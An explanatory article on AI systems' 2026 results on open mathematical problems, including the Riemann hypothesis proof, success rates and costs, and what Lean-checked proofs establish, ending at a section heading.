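# The late 2026 debate over AI, mathematicians and the checking of proofs

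## What did AI do in mathematics in 2026, and what is the debate about?

In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve, a few of them for more than a century. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's model Claude. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI produced most of the other results. In late November and early December, mathematicians and other writers argued in essays, articles and broadcasts over what these results mean for the profession, teaching and the checking of proofs.

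The systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. The mathematician Christina Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, compares them to a research team. They start from results already in the literature, choose a plan, split the problem into pieces and look for a proof of each piece. They try several approaches at once, and some AI agents oversee the others and stop work that is making no progress. They get their results this way rather than by calculating faster than people. A mathematician chooses the question and guides the search.

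AI improved quickly at mathematics. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which the problems have known answers. In February 2026 mathematicians set ten research-level questions in a week-long challenge called First Proof, and AI models solved more than half. Even so, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, from April, did not describe any single new result as a world-beating breakthrough, and nobody interviewed for it thought AI would replace mathematicians. A month later, AI settled a famous conjecture for the first time.

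### Proofs, conjectures and counterexamples

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered. One example is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can always find the solutions to a problem quickly if it can check them quickly. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. A statement that is believed to be true but has not been proved is called a conjecture. A proof is a chain of steps, each following from the earlier ones by logic alone, that covers every case the statement is about.

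Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes fits in a paragraph. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Multiplying together all the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number $N$. Dividing $N$ by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides $N$. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so $N$ has one that is missing from the list. Therefore no finite list contains every prime. For the list 2, 3 and 5, $N$ is 31, which is itself prime.

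Someone trying this recipe might conjecture that multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 always gives a prime. The first five results, 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, are all prime, but the sixth is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. That is a counterexample, a single case that shows a general claim to be false. Confirming cases alone can't prove a claim about infinitely many numbers. Pagel notes that people had checked the Riemann hypothesis numerically for the first 12 trillion relevant cases, and it was still a conjecture until November.

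Several of the 2026 results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a mathematical statement and its proof so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians call writing mathematics in such a language "formalization."

### Timeline of the main results

- May: an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane.
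- July: Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, using Anthropic's Claude Fable. The counterexample was short enough for a social media post, according to Joseph Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*.
- September 8: OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). (Who deserves the credit is in dispute.)
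- October 6: OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in a single day, the October release.
- October 26: OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported that month in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.
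- November 20: Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in Lean. With Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, he also released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which needs no outside force acting on the fluid.
- November 23: Anthropic, and OpenAI later the same day, released proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of computing problems, are different.
- December 4: OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the geometry of four-dimensional spaces, in six papers that carry that date.

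### The Riemann hypothesis

Primes get rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number $x$, roughly one whole number in $\ln x$ is prime, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that if they use this rule to estimate how many primes there are up to $x$, the percentage error shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows. They did not know how large the remaining error could get, which is the subject of the Riemann hypothesis.

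The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the version of the Riemann Hypothesis that is easiest to grasp in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. In his random model, each whole number $x$ above 1 is prime with probability $1/\ln x$, independently of the others, which gives an expected number of primes up to $n$. Under the hypothesis, the true count always stays within about $\sqrt{n}$ of that expectation, apart from factors that grow very slowly. This is roughly the error one would expect from chance. Up to one million, the model gives about 78,627 primes and the true count is 78,498. The difference is 129, well below 1,000, the square root of one million. Up to one billion, the difference is about 1,700, and the square root is about 31,600.

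Bernhard Riemann put it differently, in terms of the zeta function. For inputs $s$ greater than 1 it is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and mathematicians extend it from there to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function encodes the primes, because the same sum can also be written as a product with one factor for each prime. At some inputs it equals zero. A few of these zeros are easy to find (they sit at −2, −4, −6 and so on) and mathematicians set them aside as trivial. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on one line, the one with real part 1/2, as Andreas Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains.

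The two versions agree because each zero with real part $\beta$ adds a ripple of size about $n^{\beta}$ to the count of primes. If every zero has real part 1/2, the ripples stay near $\sqrt{n}$. Any other zeros come in mirror-image pairs, one with real part below 1/2 and one above, and the one above 1/2 would push the error above $\sqrt{n}$.

The October release already contained a partial result. OpenAI's model proved that no nontrivial zero lies more than 3/8 from the line, which caps the exponent at 7/8 instead of 1/2. Aaronson thought this weaker statement carried most of what number theorists wanted from the full one. The full proof came about six weeks later, and it also covers a generalized hypothesis about relatives of the zeta function that track primes of a particular form, such as those ending in 7. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of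 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

Almost nobody had expected the Riemann hypothesis to be false, so the answer surprised few people. But for a century mathematicians had been proving results that assume the hypothesis is true, and those results now hold without that assumption.

### What the other results mean

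The answers to the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures surprised people, since most mathematicians had expected both to be true. Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than $n$, with an exponent that approaches 1. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, reported that OpenAI's model constructed arrangements with about $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is around $10^{-38}$. This $\varepsilon$ is tiny, but any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the construction to about $n^{1.014}$ pairs.

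The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same kind undoes the first. A reader can confirm a counterexample by computing the determinant and finding two different inputs that the map sends to the same output, since no map can undo that. Few of the year's other results are nearly as easy for a person to check.

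The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid, as described by the equations, stays smooth forever or can reach infinite speed in finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. OpenAI's September proof gives a blowup under a smooth outside force, which counts as an answer under the official statement of the problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a stronger result by removing the force, so that the fluid blows up through its own motion alone.

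VP versus VNP is a question in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Its central example is a pair of formulas for square tables of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, the two still differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but nobody has found a fast way to calculate permanents, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none.

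Anthropic proved that any method for computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ table using only additions and multiplications needs at least about $e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}}$ of them, where $c$ is some positive constant. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's proof has $5/4$ in place of $4/3$. This settles the conjecture because a "fast" method takes at most $n^k$ steps for some fixed $k$, and $n^k$ equals $e^{k \ln n}$. However large $k$ is, $(\ln n)^{4/3}$ eventually exceeds $k \ln n$. The best known method takes about $2^n$ steps, so the exact number needed is still far from settled.

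Konstantin Kakaes wrote in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly newsletter on mathematics and AI, that many experts saw Valiant's conjecture as a necessary step before P versus NP. It is harder to say how big a step it was. Aaronson raised his confidence from 95% to 96% that P and NP are different.

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture relates two kinds of equivalence between spaces. Two spaces are topologically equivalent if there is a one-to-one correspondence between them that is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if there is such a correspondence that also has no corners or infinitely steep places in either direction. The function $y = x^3$ is smooth and has a continuous inverse, but it is not a smooth equivalence because the graph of its inverse, the cube root, is vertical at zero. The conjecture was that any smooth space topologically equivalent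 to the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere, and proving that a space is one requires ruling out every possible smooth equivalence with the ordinary sphere.

OpenAI's model found such spheres. The Lean proof establishes that at least one exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof does not cover the papers' further argument that there are infinitely many. It also does not cover the papers' other route to exotic spheres, which builds on work that Kim Morrison had helped to develop (Morrison, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). Morrison was delighted and invited readers to try their own AI systems on the missing Lean proof.

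### Which Millennium problems remain open

Three of the results above relate to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000, offering a million dollars for each solution. The Poincaré conjecture on that list is the three-dimensional one, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, so the December result is about a different question. In November 2026, Yam News listed P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem among those still open.

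| Problem | The question, roughly | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Is a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point always a sphere? | Proved by 2003 |
| Riemann hypothesis | How far can the count of primes stray from its expected value? | Proved in November 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | Can the equations of fluid flow break down? | Solved: they can, with or without an outside force |
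| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Does the quantum theory exist as rigorous mathematics, and does its lightest particle have positive mass? | Existence proved; the mass gap is open |
| P versus NP | Can a computer quickly find every solution that it can quickly check? | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Which features of a shape defined by equations come from simpler shapes of the same kind inside it? | Open |
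| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does a certain function reveal how many fractions solve a given cubic equation? | Open |

Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026) explains that to win a prize, a solution must be published in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must broadly accept it. Clay has awarded only one of the prizes, to Perelman in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture, and he turned it down. OpenAI said it would not seek the prize money for Navier–Stokes. On December 4, Clay said in response to the Riemann proof that a computer check alone does not satisfy the rules and that mathematicians must also understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

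### The debate

Mathematicians were worried well before the Riemann proof. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" in a lecture on July 24 at the field's largest congress, held in Philadelphia. The Jacobian conjecture had been settled days earlier.

The upheaval got its nickname on October 7, the day after OpenAI's mass release, when Aaronson (2026) published a blog post titled "The Mathocalypse". The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In the post, their nine-year-old son teases her that a robot has solved the problem of her whole career. Aaronson called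 the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history, but added that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. The nickname caught on fast, and by October 10 theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, was sharing an article from *The Conversation* headlined with the question of whether this was the mathocalypse.

The main debate followed the Riemann proof. Aaronson wrote about it on his blog on November 20, and again on November 24, after the VP versus VNP proofs. Kit Yates wrote on Substack about the fallout from the Riemann result, and Pagel asked there on November 30 what it now means to be a human mathematician. On December 1 Neil Saunders, a lecturer at City St George's, University of London, argued in Mapping Ignorance's *AI agents threaten the whole field of mathematics* (2026) that the discipline itself is in danger. He quoted the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin,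 who had said that the October release "annihilated my field of research". On December 3 Kristjan Port wrote about the unclaimed prizes in a commentary for the Estonian broadcaster ERR, and Kakaes covered the VP versus VNP proofs for *Quanta*. Others focused on whether the proofs are correct and what a computer check is worth. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote about this on November 21, and Maier on November 23. Michael Rubinstein (2026), who ran his own check at the University of Waterloo, addressed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The Clay institute followed on December 4 and Morrison on December 5. The debate is about three things. The first is what mathematicians will have left to do, and who will pay them to do it, if machines settle the hard questions. The second is proof checking, in particular whether a theorem counts as known when a computer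 has accepted its proof but nobody understands it. The third is what students should learn, and how, when a machine can do the problems for them.

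## How good is AI at solving open problems?

By early December 2026, AI had solved about a third of the 300 open problems that mathematicians write about most, sometimes with a lot of human help. OpenAI's model fully solved about one in seventeen problems on a longer list of about 4,000. The first figure is higher partly because the lists differ and partly because it covers six months of work by all the AI companies, while the second covers a single release.

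### The best-known problems

The higher figure comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a blog post of December 2, 2026, in which Damon Binder asked how many important problems AI had solved, as opposed to obscure ones. The distinction matters because of an embarrassment in October 2025, when OpenAI announced solutions to ten of Erdős's problems whose answers were already in the literature. The problems were so obscure that few people had noticed.

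Binder, with help from Anthropic's model Fable, ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature. The ranking covers every year since 1975 and shows when each problem was solved.

Between 1975 and 2025, mathematicians solved about 1% of the listed problems each year. They solved the most problems from the top 100 in 1984 and 2008, with four in each year. In the six months before Binder's post, 32 of the top 100 were solved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

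| Rank of problem | Solved 1975–2025 | Rate per year | Solved since May 2026 | Rate per year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% | 47 times |

The recent yearly rates are extrapolated from a little over half a year of results. The rows add up to 95 problems solved since May, compared with an average of about 3.5 a year before then. At the earlier rate, solving that many would have taken about 27 years.

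Some of the proofs may turn out to be wrong, but Binder thinks the period would be incredible even if several were. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of OpenAI's October results. If only that share of the 32 survived, 13 would be left, still three times the old record for a full year.

A more serious problem is that the ranking measures attention, not difficulty. Historically, people solved the ten most-discussed problems at about the same yearly rate as those ranked 101 to 300. Perhaps famous problems are harder but also attract more people, and the two effects cancel out. AI's success doesn't depend much on rank either, except that AI solved five of the top ten. Binder suggests that this was luck, or that the companies put extra effort into famous problems. Luck alone could explain it. If AI had a 32% chance of solving each of the 300 problems, it would solve five or more of the top ten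 about 18% of the time.

It would also be a mistake to assume the speed-up will continue. A new method often solves the problems within its reach quickly and then slows down, so some of the speed-up may come from a backlog that AI can clear only once. But the models are still improving, and six months of data isn't enough to tell which effect will be larger.

Binder's data contradict earlier speculation that language models are especially good at finding counterexamples. The year's first two famous results, on the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, were both counterexamples, but explicit counterexamples make up only a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the problems that people solved over the last decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up a third of both groups.

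Older lists of problems offer a rough check on the ranking, since nobody drew them up with AI in mind. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted solutions to problems from several of them, including the Millennium problems and lists by David Hilbert, Stephen Smale and Ben Green. By then AI had helped to solve the Jacobian conjecture, one of Green's problems and half of another. It has since solved two of the Millennium problems. These numbers are small but, like Binder's, they suggest that something changed in 2026.

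### The October release

Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many problems the AI tried, and OpenAI gave that number for its October release. It posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke the results down. The table below converts its percentages into approximate counts and compares each with the 4,000 problems posed.

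| Kind of result | Problems | Share of the 372 | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported results | 372 | 100% | 9.3% |
| Solved in full | about 234 | 63% | 5.9% |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% | 2.5% |
| With a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% | 3.9% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% | 2.0% |

The last two rows overlap with the others. The remaining tenth of the results are progress of other kinds, such as a better bound. A special case settles a claim for only some of the things the claim covers. For example, the Kakeya conjecture is about how small a set can be, in a space of any dimension, if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof for dimension four.

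OpenAI's model failed to fully solve about 94% of the problems. This is still a remarkable result, since these were unsolved problems from across mathematics. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. A rate can easily change that much if the company picks a different set of problems.

By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level. These 17 proofs are less than 5% of the 372, but that is the count after only four days. According to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), mathematicians will need months to get through the papers. theHigherGeometer shared a remark from a colleague of Melissa Lee's at Monash University, who found one of the papers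 unintelligible. The true number of errors is therefore probably higher, especially among the 58% of results without a complete Lean proof. Nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

An error in one paper can also invalidate a proof in another. One major result in the release concerns equations such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying. According to this result, no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. (Mathematicians have known the same about whole-number solutions since 1970.) The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, and no one had confirmed either of them by October 10.

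The problems varied a lot in importance. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, and found that the apparent proofs covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems, as ranked by AI systems. At the other end is a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about $n \log n$ steps for $n$ data points, and the new one takes about $n (\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$. Aaronson didn't expect anyone to use it soon, and knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results, although he thought some would follow once people understood the ideas.

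There is also disagreement about how original the proofs are. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He was stunned to find this trick, and two papers that relied on it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two almost unrelated problems. One could call this recombining known ideas, but people do that too. Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again.

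According to Leech and colleagues, the 199-page paper on the partial Riemann hypothesis result also describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet Frank Calegari, a number theorist, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. Combining existing methods can evidently still prove something experts thought was out of reach.

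### What a solution costs

The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. The partial Riemann result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took far more computing.

Binder arrives at a similar figure, an average of about $110 to find a solution across nine problems with usable data. Writing a proof in Lean cost more, with an average of $940 over 49 problems. The work on Navier–Stokes, which used 10,000 agents, cost about $2.7 million. All these estimates are very uncertain because the companies release little relevant information.

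Binder assumes that a person would need at least one paper's worth of work to solve such a problem, or about 0.37 years of full-time research. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 740 hours, so the AI's $110 comes to 15 cents per hour of human work. This figure is too low because it leaves out failed attempts. If the model fully solves one problem in seventeen, and a failure costs as much as a success, each full solution costs about $1,900, or $2.50 an hour. That is still far less than mathematicians are paid, even if the estimate is several times too low.

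### Why mathematics suits AI

A computer can often tell whether an answer in mathematics is correct. *AI in math*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives this as a reason that few subjects test AI reasoning so clearly. Automatic checking also makes models easier to train. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a company can repeat this on an enormous scale. No program can mark an essay or a business plan as reliably.

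A checker remains useful after training, because it can pick out a correct proof from a large number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

With 300 attempts it rises to 95%.

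Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to recognize the successful one. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts produce, on average, one correct proof and 99 wrong ones, many of which may look convincing. Someone who picks one at random will be right 1% of the time, no more often than if they had made a single attempt. A checker that accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones still lets through about five wrong proofs for each correct one. Lean matters so much to these results because it checks proofs reliably.

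The attempts probably aren't independent, however. They come from the same model, so if it misses the key idea once, it will often miss it again. In the extreme case, the model always solves 1% of problems and never solves the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each problem solve no more problems than one attempt does. In a milder case, the model has a 10% chance per attempt on a tenth of the problems and no chance on the others. The average is again 1%, and 100 attempts at each problem solve almost all of that tenth but nothing else.

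Using several different models helps less than one might hope. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the three or four models that are reasonably good at mathematics vary much less in their approaches than people do and tend to solve the same problems. Litt can prove theorems that better mathematicians have not, because he approaches them differently. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems together produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems in the second round of the First Proof challenge.

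A company can also try many problems once each. The expected number of successes is then the number of problems multiplied by the average chance of success, whether or not the attempts are independent. A 6% chance is poor for someone who wants to prove one particular theorem, but over 4,000 problems it gives about 240 solutions. OpenAI's October release looks more like this than like a prolonged effort on single problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

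### The choice of problems and the missing failures

Some problems are open only because few people have tried them. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by Paul Erdős. The same month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that many open problems had gone years without anyone tackling them directly. Some mathematicians felt that AI's constructions, though impressive, had not opened up significant new areas of theory.

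Neglect can't explain the later results, because generations of mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and Binder's list consists of the problems people write about most. The point about new theory is harder to answer, because a proof can settle a famous question without creating a new subject to study.

Epoch AI tried to avoid neglected problems by building a benchmark from problems that professional mathematicians had attempted without success. However, its *FrontierMath* includes only problems whose proposed solutions a program can check. This favours questions whose answer is a specific object, such as a construction or a formula, over ones that need a long general argument. By August, AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones, according to a writer at Understanding AI. A fixed set of problems shows how often AI succeeds, which a single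 spectacular result can't do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions.

Before October, outsiders could only guess at how often OpenAI's models failed. The writer at Understanding AI thought the company had probably solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. In September, theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that OpenAI had attempted about 500 problems and solved ten, or about 2%. Nobody has confirmed the rumour.

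The October release gave a total, which is a big improvement, but a list of the roughly 3,600 problems without a reported result would be more useful. Mathematicians could use it to see whether the failures cluster in particular fields, or whether the model does worse on problems that people have tried harder to solve. The website Left to Solve, where anyone can set an AI agent to work on one of 57,410 open problems, keeps a public "graveyard" that records each failed attempt and the reason for it.

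Most of the prompts are missing too. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published them for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning for those ten. A prompt can be one sentence that states the problem, or it can include a page of strategy from an expert. Without the other prompts, outsiders can't tell how much of the mathematics came from people.

### Elliptic curves of high rank

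In the study of elliptic curves, AI broke records without finding a new method. An elliptic curve is the graph of a certain kind of cubic equation, such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, and number theorists look for points on it whose coordinates are both fractions. One such point on this curve is $(3, 5)$, since $5^2 = 3^3 - 2$. The tangent line at $(3, 5)$ meets the curve again at another, $(129/100, 383/1000)$. Drawing lines through known points in this way produces infinitely many more.

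The rank of a curve is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to produce all the others. This curve has rank 1, because $(3, 5)$ is enough. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so mathematicians look for curves with higher and higher ranks. Finding 30 independent points on a curve proves that its rank is at least 30, and a computer can check that the points are independent.

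The last human advance in the record rank of an elliptic curve, to at least 29, took 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. In August 2026, Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31. It took only days to beat the record, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. By November, AI-assisted searches had reached 32.

Quanta Magazine's article about the search that month was headlined *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Whether ranks have a limit is still an open question, and a new record can't settle it, because a curve of higher rank might or might not exist. Settling it requires a general argument. AI didn't find one here, but that doesn't mean it can't find them for other problems, since the Riemann proof came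 in the same month and covers infinitely many zeros at once.

### Is AI superhuman at solving open problems?

Binder calls AI "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems" and compares the shock to what professional Go players felt after DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Go is a contest between people, so the professionals could keep playing each other even as the machines improved. But mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. Binder notes that whole subfields have faded once someone solved their interesting problems, as invariant theory did after Hilbert, and asks whether mathematicians could be replaced like the people who once did calculations for a living.

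Go also makes "superhuman" easy to define, because a program and a person play on the same board and one of them wins. Open problems allow a less even comparison, because they are by definition problems that people have failed to solve. Every AI success on them is something no person had done, and the comparison leaves out the thousands of problems that people solved earlier.

Binder's claim still holds if it is about the number of problems solved. AI solved 95 of the top 300 in about six months, while the whole profession, with the same problems available, had averaged fewer than four a year for half a century. No plausible number of faulty proofs would close that gap.

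The numbers don't show that AI can solve every problem a person can. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* defines a "vastly superhuman" system as one that would return a formal proof or disproof, within a couple of hours, for any problem a human mathematician could solve in, say, ten years.

The October model probably fell well short of this definition. In a decade, at the historical rate of 1% a year, people would have solved nearly 10%, or about 350, of the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI reported nothing. That rate comes from much more famous problems, so the true number could be quite different, but a system that met the definition would have solved every problem that people would have solved in that decade. Newer models have done better, and have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

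Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated in October that AI made them about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it could often do in minutes what would have taken them hours. They wrote that the rest of their work was coming up with ideas for theorems, writing things down and reorganizing them until they were clear, and that AI was still bad at some of this.

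## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

If Lean accepts a proof, one precisely worded statement follows from a short list of axioms. A person still has to check that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. If it does, and the proof doesn't rely on a bug in the checking program, the theorem holds, even if nobody understands why. The Riemann hypothesis was in roughly this state in the days after Alpöge's release.

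### How Lean works

Lean first appeared in 2013. With it, mathematicians don't have to recheck an argument by hand each time they fix a mistake in it, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The following file is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
import Mathlib

def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
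    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, mul_add]⟩
```

The first line loads Mathlib. The `def` line defines "even": a natural number $n$ is even if there is some $k$ with $n = 2k$. `Prop` marks this as a statement, something that can be true or false. The `theorem` lines take two natural numbers $m$ and $n$, assume that both are even, and name these assumptions `hm` and `hn`. The conclusion, that $m + n$ is even, comes after the colon.

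The last three lines are the proof. Since $m$ is even, it is twice some number, which the first `obtain` line names $a$. The next line does the same for $n$ and $b$. The `exact` line gives $a + b$ as the number whose double is $m + n$. It justifies this by rewriting $m + n$ as $2a + 2b$ and using the rule that $2(a + b) = 2a + 2b$. Mathlib has a proof of that rule under the name `mul_add`. For example, if $m = 6$ and $n = 10$, then $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, and $m + n = 16$ is twice $a + b = 8$.

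These three lines are instructions called tactics. Lean runs them to build a proof term, a version of the argument with nothing left out. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, just as ℕ is the type of the natural numbers, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The proof term here is a function that takes two numbers, with proofs that both are even, and returns a proof that their sum is even. Lean's kernel works out the proof term's type and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement.

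The kernel is the only part of Lean that has to work correctly. A faulty tactic or an AI system's mistake may produce a bad proof term, but the kernel then rejects it. In *Lean*, the notes from a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that this makes Lean a natural fit for mathematics done with AI. The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter how it was found.

Suppose someone typed `3 * k` instead of `2 * k` in the definition of "even." Lean would still accept the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, unchanged, because the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three. The file would then contain a correct proof of a theorem with a misleading name. The kernel can't detect this because the logic contains no separate standard for what "even" should mean, so a person has to read the definition.

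### The form of the Riemann proof

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as Lean code, with only a four-page note describing the ideas. The code has about 17 million lines and no comments, and volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it, as Maier reported. Mathlib, which people have been building for years, has about 2.5 million lines, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought the proof was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written.

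Alpöge had also produced a draft in ordinary prose with Claude but chose not to publish it. In a note, Alpöge described it as more than 250,000 pages of "slop." Three days later, Alpöge said that this figure was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Even 60,000 pages was too long for anyone to check by reading.

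No one can realistically read the code, either. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that reading it at the speed people read English prose would take more than 13 working years, not counting time to think about it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Terence Tao places the proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

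### The few lines that people have to read

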